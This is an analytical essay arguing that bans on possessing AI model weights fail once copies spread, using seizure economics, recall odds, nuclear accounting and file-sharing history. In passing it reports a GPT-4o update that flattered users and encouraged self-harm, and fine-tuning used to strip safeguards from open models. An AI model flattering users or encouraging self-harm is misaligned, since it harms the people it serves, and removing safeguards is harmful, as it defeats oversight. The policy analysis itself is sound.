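# Why controls on possessing AI model weights fail once the weights have spread

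## Possession bans and model weights

Most countries limit who may possess firearms, explosives and narcotics, and policymakers now face the question of whether similar rules could cover the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such a rule would apply to a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes a trained model work and that anyone with enough hardware can run. Unlike the holder of a rifle, the holder of this file can copy it in hours for a few dollars and still have the original, which directly affects whether a ban can succeed.

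Possession control is any policy that reduces harm by limiting who holds a thing. It includes outright bans, seizure, custody rules and limits on transfer.

### Possession offences and conduct offences

A possession offence is the crime of having a prohibited thing, such as an unlicensed firearm, whether or not the holder does any harm with it. A conduct offence is the crime of doing a prohibited act, such as shooting someone, whether or not the gun is licensed.

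Legislators punish possession so that the state can act before harm occurs. In *Policing Possession*, a hostile study of the American practice, Dubber (2001) argued that these offences treat the threat of harm as the crime, so the system has already failed once somebody gets hurt. Possession offences also suit prosecutors because they are easy to detect and prove. For the simplest ones, the police have to find the item and tie it to a person, but need not show what the person did with it. The defendant in *Apprendi v. New Jersey*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2000, had fired several rifle shots into the home of a black family in an otherwise white neighbourhood, but he was sentenced for three counts of possession. Dubber put the number of possession offences in New York law at 153, and one in five of the prison or jail sentences that New York courts imposed in 1998 was for one of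 them.

People have long disputed whether it is fair to punish someone who has hurt nobody. Dubber thought that possession offences broke nearly every principle criminal lawyers cherish, and some lawyers would keep only those that require a further criminal purpose or punish a failure to keep a dangerous object safe. The same dispute would arise over a ban on possessing weights. But even a fair ban can be useless, and its usefulness depends a good deal on what it covers.

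Possession bans rely on three properties of the banned object. First, it is scarce. Making a gun takes steel, machine tools and labor, so the supply is limited and comes from fairly few places. Second, it is physical, so if one person has it, another does not. A dealer who sells a pistol has one fewer, and an officer who confiscates one reduces the number in circulation by one. Third, the police can find, seize and destroy it, since a gun takes up space, shows up on a scanner and can be melted down. Real contraband meets these conditions only roughly, but usually well enough that each seizure leaves its owners or sellers with less.

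Unlike a physical object, model weights can be given to someone else while the original stays where it was. They can still be scarce while a developer keeps the only copies on machines it controls, and during that time an inspector would know where to look. This state is custody, in which known parties have all the copies and a government can hold those parties to account. Its opposite is diffusion, the spread of copies to holders who are too many or too hidden for anyone to find.

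### Weights, downloads and hosted access

An AI model's weights are a very long series of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A 2024 report on model weights by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them as values the model learns during training, when its developer runs large numbers of examples through it. The model's architecture and training procedure also affect its performance, but the weights are what the developer's spending produces. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense and pays only for inference, the running of a trained model to get output from it.

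An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta did with its Llama models. The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers and customers use it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights.

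Bengio and colleagues place these options on a spectrum. It runs from Google's Flamingo, which outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications, APIs and hosted fine-tuning, to downloadable models such as DeepSeek's R1, and ends with models whose developers publish weights, data and code without restriction. The step from hosted fine-tuning to downloadable models matters far more for possession control than the others, because it is the first at which outsiders get the weights file itself.

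A provider that keeps a model's weights to itself can check who its customers are, monitor use for signs of abuse, enforce its terms, patch faults and withdraw the model entirely, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Their example is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025. After release, outside testers found that the updated model flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Customers did not have to install or agree to anything, because they were using OpenAI's copy of the model.

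A developer can suspend a model just as quickly, and for every user. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the shutdown came late that same Friday. The order was blunt and cut off American customers whom it did not concern, but the government wanted people to stop using the models, and they did so within a day.

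No one could carry out such an order for a downloaded model. The developer does not know who has the file and, as the NTIA points out, cannot rescind access or moderate use. Developers often pair a model with filters that block harmful requests or answers, but users who run the model on their own computers can leave the filters out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but further fine-tuning can undo that training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If the developer later releases a fix, nobody has to install it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, could not have gone through the reversal that GPT-4o did.

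Hosted models also have weak safeguards. Users "jailbreak" them with clever prompts, and the NTIA notes that fine-tuning through a provider's API can also strip out protections. The advantage of hosting is that providers can close the account or change the model when they notice the abuse.

### Release, leak and theft

Weights leave a developer in three ways: release, leak and theft. In a release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for download. Most developers use platforms such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models, but the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another without central control. In a leak, the weights get out through someone the developer had trusted with them. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, when weights meant for approved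 researchers appeared online for everyone. In a theft, an intruder takes weights that the developer never meant to share with outsiders.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The nearest case since then is the breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, and for a limited number of them the breach also exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, wrote that the intruders had accessed incomplete model weights, although the company had said in its first notice that it had detected no access to customers' models.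 Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives. The breach falls short of the theft of a leading developer's best model, since the files were unfinished and belonged to customers, and the accounts describe access to them but no later use. It does show that weights are also stored outside the developer's own systems, and that a company's first assessment of a breach can be wrong.

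The law's options depend on how the weights get out. In a release, a named publisher chooses to publish the weights on a particular date, so a rule can apply to that publisher beforehand. An investigation of a leak can at least start with a list of people who had access. A thief may be unknown but may also want to keep the weights private, so a theft can leave one hidden copy rather than the thousands of public copies that follow a release. That single copy could still be worse than many releases, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and Bengio and colleagues observe that thieves could remove the safeguards without facing the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate company. If the thief does share the weights, they spread as they would if the developer had published them.

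### The claim about timing

Controls on possessing model weights may work only before the weights spread. Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, "there is no way to implement a wholesale ...". Their reason is that a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored at home or uploaded elsewhere. A recall, meaning an attempt to remove copies after they have left the developer, therefore depends on the cooperation of people the developer cannot identify. In 2024, the NTIA concluded that because it is hard to "un-release" weights, restrictions will be most effective on models that have not yet spread widely.

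Some control is still possible after an irreversible release. Bengio and colleagues grant that a takedown is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, even though motivated ones can still find a copy. A rule that stops only casual users could prevent a good deal of the abuse that thousands of people commit half on impulse, but it would do very little about a harm that takes one determined holder. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, yet he argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. The thesis here concerns only control over who holds the file, not regulation in general.

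### Which models the question concerns

Most open-weight models are lawful and useful, and there is no serious case for treating the people who hold them as suspects. Companies use them because they are cheap and good enough. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, and that the makers of the coding tool Cursor built one of their own models on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. Some open-weight models are American, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Officials in Washington worry about dependence on the Chinese models, but by November 2026 they had only discussed requiring companies to disclose their use.

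Open-weight models have benefits besides their price. Developers can adapt them to a minority language that no large company serves, or to taking medical notes. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, though this also prevents the developer from watching for misuse. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Even people who want stricter rules tend not to call for a ban. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that open models should face the same risk-reduction duties as closed ones, and called banning them "a terrible idea".

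Possession controls concern a much smaller class of models, those that a developer or government judges too dangerous for general possession. That judgement is hard to make. A common measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release would add to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By this measure, releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of hard drives, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

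Developers already draw such lines for hosted models. When Anthropic launched its two models in June 2026, it opened Fable 5 to all users but restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Such a line may not hold for long across the industry. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that lag persists, anyone could download a model with an ability that one company now reserves for a few partners about a year later.

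## How seizure controls physical goods, and what cheap copying changes

A ban on possessing something can reduce harm in four ways. Seizures reduce the number of banned items in circulation. They also raise the price, because sellers pass on the expense of replacing what they lose. Punishment deters people from holding the item. A possession charge also lets the police act against someone before that person has hurt anybody. The effects on supply and price depend on how much it costs to replace a lost item, and replacing a file costs close to nothing. Deterrence and early intervention depend on whether the police can find the holder, which cheap copying makes harder but not impossible.

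Most of the economics of enforcement comes from research on illegal drugs, because economists have studied few other kinds of contraband as closely. Unlike rifles and model weights, drugs are used up, so people buy them repeatedly.

### Stock and price

When police confiscate a pistol or a kilogram of cocaine, the loss lasts until someone supplies another, which for cocaine does not take long. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, explain that if police seize a third of all drugs year after year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram users consume. Recent figures fit this. Cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, yet consumption there has risen sharply since 2015, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). Worldwide seizures reached a record 2,275 tons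 in 2023, but a UN summary on ReliefWeb put production at 3,708 tons, also a record. Seizure has a lasting effect on the stock only when the good is slow or difficult to replace, such as highly enriched uranium.

In drug markets seizure works mainly through the price. The standard account is "Risks and Prices", a 1986 paper by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, which Caulkins and Reuter restate and update. Dealers are in business to make money, so they add the costs of enforcement to what they charge. Those costs include compensation for the chance of going to prison, much as deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers. In its simplest form:

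p = m / (1 − s) + r

Here p is the price, m is the marginal cost (the cost of producing and delivering one more unit), s is the share of units that the authorities seize, and r is the extra pay per unit that sellers want for their legal risk. A seller must supply 1/(1 − s) units for each one that reaches a buyer, and pays m for each unit supplied.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, derived a fuller version for a competitive market in which a seller who gets caught loses the goods and pays a penalty. If F is the penalty per unit caught, then r = sF/(1 − s). Marginal cost in their model is what the good would cost in a legal market plus what the seller spends on avoiding the police. The second part covers slower but less visible transport and the expense of doing business without courts to enforce contracts.

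If a good has a marginal cost of $800 and the authorities seize a fifth of the units, the seller has to supply 1.25 units for each one sold, so the cost per sale, m/(1 − s), is $1,000. Seizure therefore adds $200 to the price before the seller charges for the risk of arrest.

Caulkins and Reuter attribute only 8 to 11% of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 to the seizure of drugs and assets. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24%, and compensation for the risk of injury or death at the hands of other criminals 33%. The drug itself is cheap to replace near its source. A gram that sold for over $100 in Chicago cost barely $1 when it left Colombia. Smuggling a kilogram of cocaine from Bogotá to Miami added about $13,500 to its price, while FedEx would carry a kilogram of a legal good between the same cities for less than $50. So even with a physical good, much of what enforcement adds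 to the price is compensation for the risk of prison or violence.

Higher prices reduce drug use only as far as buyers respond to them. Becker and colleagues take the price elasticity of demand for drugs to be about −0.5, so a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 5% and leaves buyers spending more in total. More enforcement also does not reliably raise prices. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a US cocaine seller's risk of incarceration was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further, though the studies available to them were few and weak. The formula therefore explains why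 seizure raises sellers' costs better than it predicts the effect of more arrests.

### What the first copy costs, and the second

Model weights have an unusual cost structure. The first copy is very expensive and every later one is nearly free.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, puts the cost of training a model with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) at $2.75 million. That figure assumes renting 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each for the roughly 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. The same report cites a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a larger Chinese model. Arcee AI, a small American start-up, spent roughly $20 million on Trinity-Large-Thinking, an open-weight model with around 400 billion parameters, according to The Decoder. This was about half of the venture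 capital Arcee had raised. The company trained the base model on 2,048 newer Nvidia chips for 33 days. If the $20 million covered only that run, the cost would be more than $12 per chip-hour, so it probably covers other work too.

A trained AI model is a set of files that fits on an ordinary hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection running at 1 gigabit per second transfers that much data in about 2.2 hours. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer takes about 22 hours.

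Some capable models are much smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering paper about running it on older chips, describes a format that stores most of them in 4 bits each. The resulting model takes up roughly 0.15 TB, which can be copied in about 20 minutes at a gigabit per second. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, in the developer's own tests, Flash at its highest reasoning setting beat the previous best open model at code and mathematical reasoning, though it had much less knowledge than the larger model in its family.

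If the storage and bandwidth for one more copy cost an assumed $5, the second copy costs one four-millionth of the $20 million Arcee spent on the first. Someone who buys bandwidth at a premium could pay several times as much, but even a tenfold error would not alter the argument. A gun maker also spends heavily before producing the first gun, but every later gun still takes steel and labor.

The effect of a seizure depends on the cost of replacement, which depends on whether another copy survives. If the authorities confiscated every copy of Arcee's weights, Arcee would have to train the model again at roughly the original cost. If one copy remained on a drive they did not know about, replacing the rest would cost $5 each. In the formula, m therefore falls from millions of dollars to $5 as soon as one copy is out of the authorities' reach.

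### The formula applied to a file

With a marginal cost of $5 and the same seizure rate of one fifth, m/(1 − s) is $6.25. Seizure adds $1.25 to the price of a copy, compared with $200 for the $800 good. Much higher seizure rates would not help a great deal, as the values of m/(1 − s) show:

| Share seized | Good with m = $800 | File with m = $5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800 | $5 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $6.25 |
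| 50% | $1,600 | $10 |
| 90% | $8,000 | $50 |
| 99% | $80,000 | $500 |

The authorities would have to seize 199 of every 200 copies to make a copy cost $1,000 through seizure alone, and no police force comes near that rate for any good that people want.

Seizing a fifth of the supply raises the price of both cocaine and a copied model by 25%, but it adds a much smaller percentage to the total cost of using the model. Running a large model takes hardware that costs thousands of dollars, so another $1.25 for the copy makes little difference, whereas the drug is most of what a cocaine user pays. Seizure would therefore deter model users less even if, as an economist might object, buyers respond to percentages rather than dollar amounts.

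The other term, r, does not depend on the cost of copying. If the law imposed a penalty worth $10,000 for each unit caught, and caught a fifth of them, sellers would want $2,500 per unit for the risk whether they sold rifles or files. This would restore most of the price effect, but only if people had to get the file from someone who wanted to be paid for the risk. Much sharing of weights is already free, and people who share out of conviction or carelessness don't charge for the risk. Every recipient can also become a supplier at once, with no factory or smuggling route, so a high price would invite competition from the first customers. And a supplier in a country without the ban faces no legal risk there and can undercut everyone who does. Cocaine from such a country would still need a courier willing to carry it across a border, whereas people elsewhere can download a file directly unless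 governments block the connection.

Seizure has an even weaker effect on the stock of copies. If 10,000 people held a banned model and police deleted all but ten of the copies, ten rounds of copying would bring the total back above 10,000, provided every holder passed the file to one new person in each round. With gigabit connections, this would take about 22 hours. Holders are unlikely to be this diligent, but recovery depends on how much people want the file and how much they fear the law, and hardly at all on the cost or speed of copying. Using a model also does not reduce the stock, whereas a cocaine market needs fresh supply every week because its customers consume the product.

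### Deterrence and early intervention

Punishment can still discourage people from holding weights, however cheap the copies are. The economic theory goes back to a 1968 essay, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the severity of the punishment and everything else that affects the choice, such as the income a person could earn legally. Other things equal, raising the probability or severity reduces the number of offences, and this reasoning does not require the banned thing to be scarce.

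Punishment deters possession only if people get caught. A regular cocaine user buys repeatedly, giving the police another chance with each purchase, while someone who wants a model needs only one download and can then disconnect the computer. Harsher sentences probably would not make up for the lower chance of conviction. If offenders cared only about the expected penalty, the legislature could offset a fall in that chance from one in five to one in a thousand by multiplying the punishment by 200. But Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the sentence, and adds that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence seems excessive. The estimates are for crimes such as robbery and burglary and do not carry over to computer files, but long sentences would probably meet similar resistance there,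 since few jurors would send a hobbyist to prison for decades over a download.

Seizure also becomes less of a threat when the number of holders grows faster than enforcement does. Caulkins and Reuter call this "enforcement swamping", a term they take from Kleiman. If sales grow tenfold while enforcement resources grow fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves. A popular model could gain ten times as many holders in a week, and no government could hire investigators that quickly. For the same reason, Caulkins and Reuter expect enforcement to do more to prevent a mass market than to shrink an existing one. In a small market, they argue, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and a modest police effort puts each of them at considerable risk. They admit that the evidence is thin, because it is hard to measure a market that never formed. The argument for acting early is, if anything,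 stronger for weights, because a mass market in drugs needs continuous supply, while people who have copied a model's weights can keep using them without resupply.

A ban would also deter some holders more than others. A bank, university or software company has many lawful alternatives and much to lose, so on Becker's account it would delete a banned model promptly. Someone who wants the model for a serious crime expects a larger gain and already risks a worse sentence for the crime itself. A ban could therefore remove the model from almost all law-abiding holders' computers, leaving fewer places to steal it from, but have little effect on the people it was meant to stop.

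Of the controls used on physical goods, easy copying weakens the possession charge least. American prosecutors often bring drug possession charges against people they suspect of something more. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study, based on a 1997 survey of inmates, which found that the great majority of those imprisoned for drug possession had been involved in distribution, often in minor roles, and that some had been convicted of possession through a plea bargain. A file on a suspect's disk could support such a charge just as a packet of cocaine does. If investigators have reason to think that someone is planning an attack with the help of a banned model, they can arrest that person for having the weights before the attack takes place. The arrest serves its purpose, which is to stop that person, even though thousands of other copies exist.

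However, police would usually need some other lead before they searched, such as a threat or a suspicious purchase. They might also have trouble proving what they had found. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that after a download, other people can fine-tune a model, combine it with others or compress it. Each change alters the file, so a ban on one exact file would be easy to evade. A law that also covered everything derived from that file would need a test that courts could trust to show what came from the original.

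### Why a missing kilogram shows

Advocates of international control over AI often look to nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes this system as centred on material accountancy, in which inspectors quantify and track the nuclear material in a country and back up the accounts with seals, cameras and inspections.

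Inspectors account for enriched uranium much as a warehouse accounts for stock. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105. If inspectors find 104, a kilogram is missing and the operator has to explain where it went. A thief who takes a little at a time might hide the losses within the measurement error, but a large diversion leaves a gap because uranium that has been taken is no longer in the plant.

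Now suppose a developer starts the year with one copy of its weights and neither receives nor ships any. It should end the year with one copy, and it will, even if an intruder copied the file in March. Because copying leaves no shortfall, an inspector could count the developer's files correctly every day and still not detect a theft. Counting is also awkward in practice because, as Barnett notes, ordinary training already spreads many instances of a model across different chips and saves numerous checkpoints, the intermediate versions from which training can resume.

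Other parts of nuclear practice carry over somewhat better. Access logs and limits on how much data can leave a building serve the same purpose as cameras and seals, and can reveal copying as it happens. But they have to work every time. If a camera fails at a uranium plant, inspectors can still weigh the uranium and find that some is missing, whereas copying weights leaves the developer's files unchanged, so checking them later won't reveal a missed transfer. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be easy for data centre inspectors to verify that security is good enough to prevent the theft of chips, but harder to verify the much higher level needed to protect weights.

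Inspectors can account for chips because they are physical objects that can be counted and given unique identifiers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists accounting as something that uranium and specialised AI chips have in common, but finds no obvious nuclear model for verification centred on software or hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both are long industrial processes that require specialised equipment. However, it finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, which would be like enriched uranium that anybody could duplicate at home.

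### Encryption or centrifuges

Gomes writes that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" because their weights are digital files that people can distribute instantly. He thinks export controls work reasonably well on objects that are material and traceable, but that the attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because code is so easy to copy. He concludes that governments should control hardware instead.

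The comparison between encryption software and model weights holds for weights that are already public. Blocking the export of an encryption program from the United States achieved nothing once the program had reached users abroad, and the same economics apply to weights that can be copied for $5. Gomes claims little more than this. He describes the similarity as regulatory, in that both circulate as digital artifacts and so weaken any strategy of containing their distribution.

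The comparison with encryption works less well for the period before release. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description of the method, so even perfect control over existing copies would not have kept the technology scarce for long. A published description of a leading AI model is much less useful to someone without the chips, data and money to train one. In this respect, weights are more like enriched uranium than encryption. Few organisations can make the first copy, governments know who most of them are, and an export rule can apply to them while they still have every copy.

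The United States has tried such rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how its export controls expanded from chips in 2022 to weights in January 2025, when a new framework covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers. The government withdrew the framework that May but kept the legal powers behind it, and in June 2026 it imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. Anthropic could cut off access and restore it within three weeks because the weights had stayed on computers that it or its partners controlled, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s could not cut off access to programs already circulating abroad.

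## Whether every copy can be found and deleted

The authorities can delete a copy of a model's weights only if they find it, and their chance of finding every copy falls quickly as the number of holders grows.

### The odds of a complete recall

Suppose that n people each hold one copy, that the authorities destroy any given copy with probability d, and that success with one holder has no bearing on success with the next. The probability that no copy survives is then:

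P = d^n

Police would consider it a success to destroy 95% of the local drug supply. If each copy of a model likewise had a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying every copy would be 86% with 3 copies, 36% with 20 and 0.6% with 100. With 100 copies, five would survive on average.

| Chance of destroying each copy | 3 copies | 20 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
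| 90% | 73% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Rearranging the formula gives the success rate that a recall needs, d = P^(1/n). For a 90% chance of complete recall from 100 holders, d has to be about 99.9%, which allows about one failure in 950 attempts. With 100,000 holders, the same chance of complete recall allows about one failure in 950,000. Popular open-weight models may well have that many holders, since gpt-oss-120b alone had millions of downloads a month, although one company can account for a lot of them.

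A second sweep would probably miss most of the copies that the first one missed, because the reason they survived would usually still apply. Perhaps nobody knew about the holder, or the drive is in a country that refuses to cooperate. If the second sweep did find 95% of what remained, a copy would have only a 0.25% chance of surviving both, and the chance of clearing all 100 would rise to 78%.

The formula also assumes that the holders are independent, which real holders are not. Sometimes this helps the authorities. If the 100 copies belong to ten companies with ten copies each, and each company deletes either all of its copies or none, there are only ten chances to fail, and the probability of complete recall is 60%. So n should count separate holders rather than files. Dependence can also hurt the authorities. News of the first arrest gives other holders a reason to hide the file or make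 a spare, so d may fall as the campaign goes on.

A complete recall is even less likely when some holders are harder to deal with than others. Suppose that 95 of the 100 are companies and universities that each delete the file with 99% probability, while the other five are determined to keep it and the authorities have only a 20% chance of destroying each of their copies. The average success rate is still 95%, but the chance of a complete recall drops from 0.6% to about 0.01%. In general, if holders are independent and the average success rate is fixed, the chance of destroying every copy is highest when all holders are equally easy to deal with. A realistic mix of many obedient holders and a few stubborn ones therefore gives a lower chance than the simple model suggests.

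Even a recall that deletes almost every copy gains little time if people still want the file. On the earlier assumptions about copying, the number of copies would pass 10,000 again in about 22 hours if ten survived, and in about 31 hours if only one did. Destroying nine of the last ten copies would therefore delay the recovery by about nine hours.

### What file-sharing theory predicts

The entertainment industry faced the same problem with music and films. In 2002, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, examined whether copy protection or legal action could stop people from sharing files. The four engineers worked for Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in copy protection, yet they concluded that neither method was likely to work for long. They used "darknet" to mean every network and technology that people use to share digital content,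 including discs passed between friends, which is broader than the hidden websites the word suggests today.

The theory makes three assumptions: some users of any widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy, users will copy a file if doing so is possible and interesting, and high-bandwidth channels connect those users. If all three hold, protection has to fail only once, because the first unprotected copy supplies everyone else.

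The first assumption holds completely for open-weight models. A record company could hope that nobody would break the copy protection on its discs, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file without any protection. The assumption fails for hosted models, because users receive only the model's answers, not the file. Biddle and colleagues explicitly exclude military, industrial and personal secrets because their owners don't distribute them widely. A leading developer's unpublished weights are an industrial secret.

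The assumption about bandwidth was doubtful in 2002 and is much safer now. The engineers thought that only users who were very determined or very short of money would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. Most users then had 56-kilobit-per-second modems, which would have taken about four and a half years to transfer a 1-terabyte file. A gigabit connection takes about two hours. Many home connections upload far more slowly, and at 20 megabits per second the same file takes between four and five days. That would discourage casual sharing, but BitTorrent lets many holders upload different pieces at once, and anyone can send a hard drive by post.

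For large models, the weakest assumption is that users will want to copy the file. A song appeals to millions of people and plays on any computer. Biddle and colleagues thought a darknet needs, among other things, "rendering devices", the equipment that turns a file into something people can use. For a terabyte of weights, the rendering device is a small cluster of AI chips. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, but most households can't afford even a few. The crowd that copies a large model is therefore likely to be much smaller than the crowd that copied pop songs, but 100 holders are enough to defeat a recall.

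The same paper's history shows that enforcement can seriously damage a file-sharing network. Copyright owners closed the early music servers with threatening letters, because each server was a single target. Napster left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them. A court ordered it to block certain searches and then to police the whole network, and users left as the selection shrank. Gnutella had no central index, but most of its users downloaded without sharing anything, so a tiny fraction supplied most of the files. Those suppliers were not anonymous, so lawyers could take legal action against them.

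People who download a file without sharing it make the network easier to suppress, but they don't make existing copies easier to recall. If the authorities shut down the handful of big suppliers, new users have trouble finding the file, but everyone who already has it keeps it, and even those who never shared it could start later. Action against the main suppliers might therefore cut new downloads of a banned model sharply while hardly reducing the number of copies.

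Biddle and colleagues expected that if the law destroyed the global file-sharing networks, sharing would retreat into small groups such as families, student dormitories and colleagues. Popular files would still spread between groups because people belong to several. Biddle and colleagues could hardly imagine how anyone would observe this sharing if users encrypted it strongly and avoided strangers. But they also thought that even weak copy protection would be highly effective if the groups were isolated. The theory is therefore strongest for files that many people want and that pass between connected groups. At first, few people may want stolen weights, and the groups that hold them may be isolated.

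### Stolen weights in a few hands

A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, because publishing them would give every rival the same advantage. There may then be only one stolen copy, or a few under one command, but a small n doesn't help when d is close to zero, as it is here because no police force can raid a foreign intelligence service. If the victim knows which state has the file, the situation fits neither custody nor diffusion, since the copy's location is known but nobody can hold that state to account. The state could still do serious harm with the model, but the theft would not put the model on thousands of other computers unless someone else stole it from that state.

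Criminals are more likely to sell. Each buyer can resell the file, so the first sale creates a competitor. A seller who understands this will look for a few rich customers rather than many poor ones, which leaves police some time to trace the file. A criminal might also demand a ransom from the developer, but the developer could not check that the criminal had deleted the file after being paid.

Containment is most likely to work in a third case, where a small, known group has the weights. Barnett thinks that if someone shared a dangerous model with a limited group instead of posting it publicly, authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further. With three holders and a 95% success rate for each, they would have an 86% chance of removing every copy under the formula. But he adds that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied the weights again in the meantime.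 Making another copy takes a couple of hours over a fast connection, so investigators who start the next morning may already have an incomplete list of holders.

Known groups have leaked weights before, as with Meta's first LLaMA model. Weights also leaked from Mistral, as the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites both leaks as irreversible losses of leading models, though it treats one of them as debatable. RAND writes that once a model is public, securing specific copies no longer has any value.

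Unauthorised access to a hosted model is easier to remedy than the spread of its weights, because the developer can end the access without having to recover any file. According to the 2026 newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026.

### Proving that a copy is gone

Even if the authorities deleted every copy, they might not be able to prove it. Barnett argues that once other governments know a model exists, its developer may have no way to show them that it has deleted every copy. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

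Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, as instances and checkpoints, and all of them have to be deleted. A tamper-proof log of everything the developer did would help, but Barnett warns that someone might still extract weights from the hardware in ways that the log did not record. The developer itself might want to keep a secret copy of a valuable model, and it has much better access to the machines than any intruder. If inspectors arrive only after training has finished, they cannot rule out that someone took a copy earlier.

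Barnett is concerned about what he calls catastrophically dangerous models. These include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, greatly help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. If a developer trained such a model and then promised to delete it, he would still want other parties to monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for weights leaving its systems. He considers both developing and publicly releasing such models almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that governments should prevent their training.

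That standard of proof is demanding, partly because Barnett's paper concerns agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where one hidden copy could defeat the agreement. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. A domestic court can accept weaker proof, such as a sworn statement from the company, because the company remains within its jurisdiction. The court can send an auditor and punish the executives if the statement turns out to be false. So proof of deletion by a lawful company may be good enough for a domestic court well before it can satisfy a foreign government.

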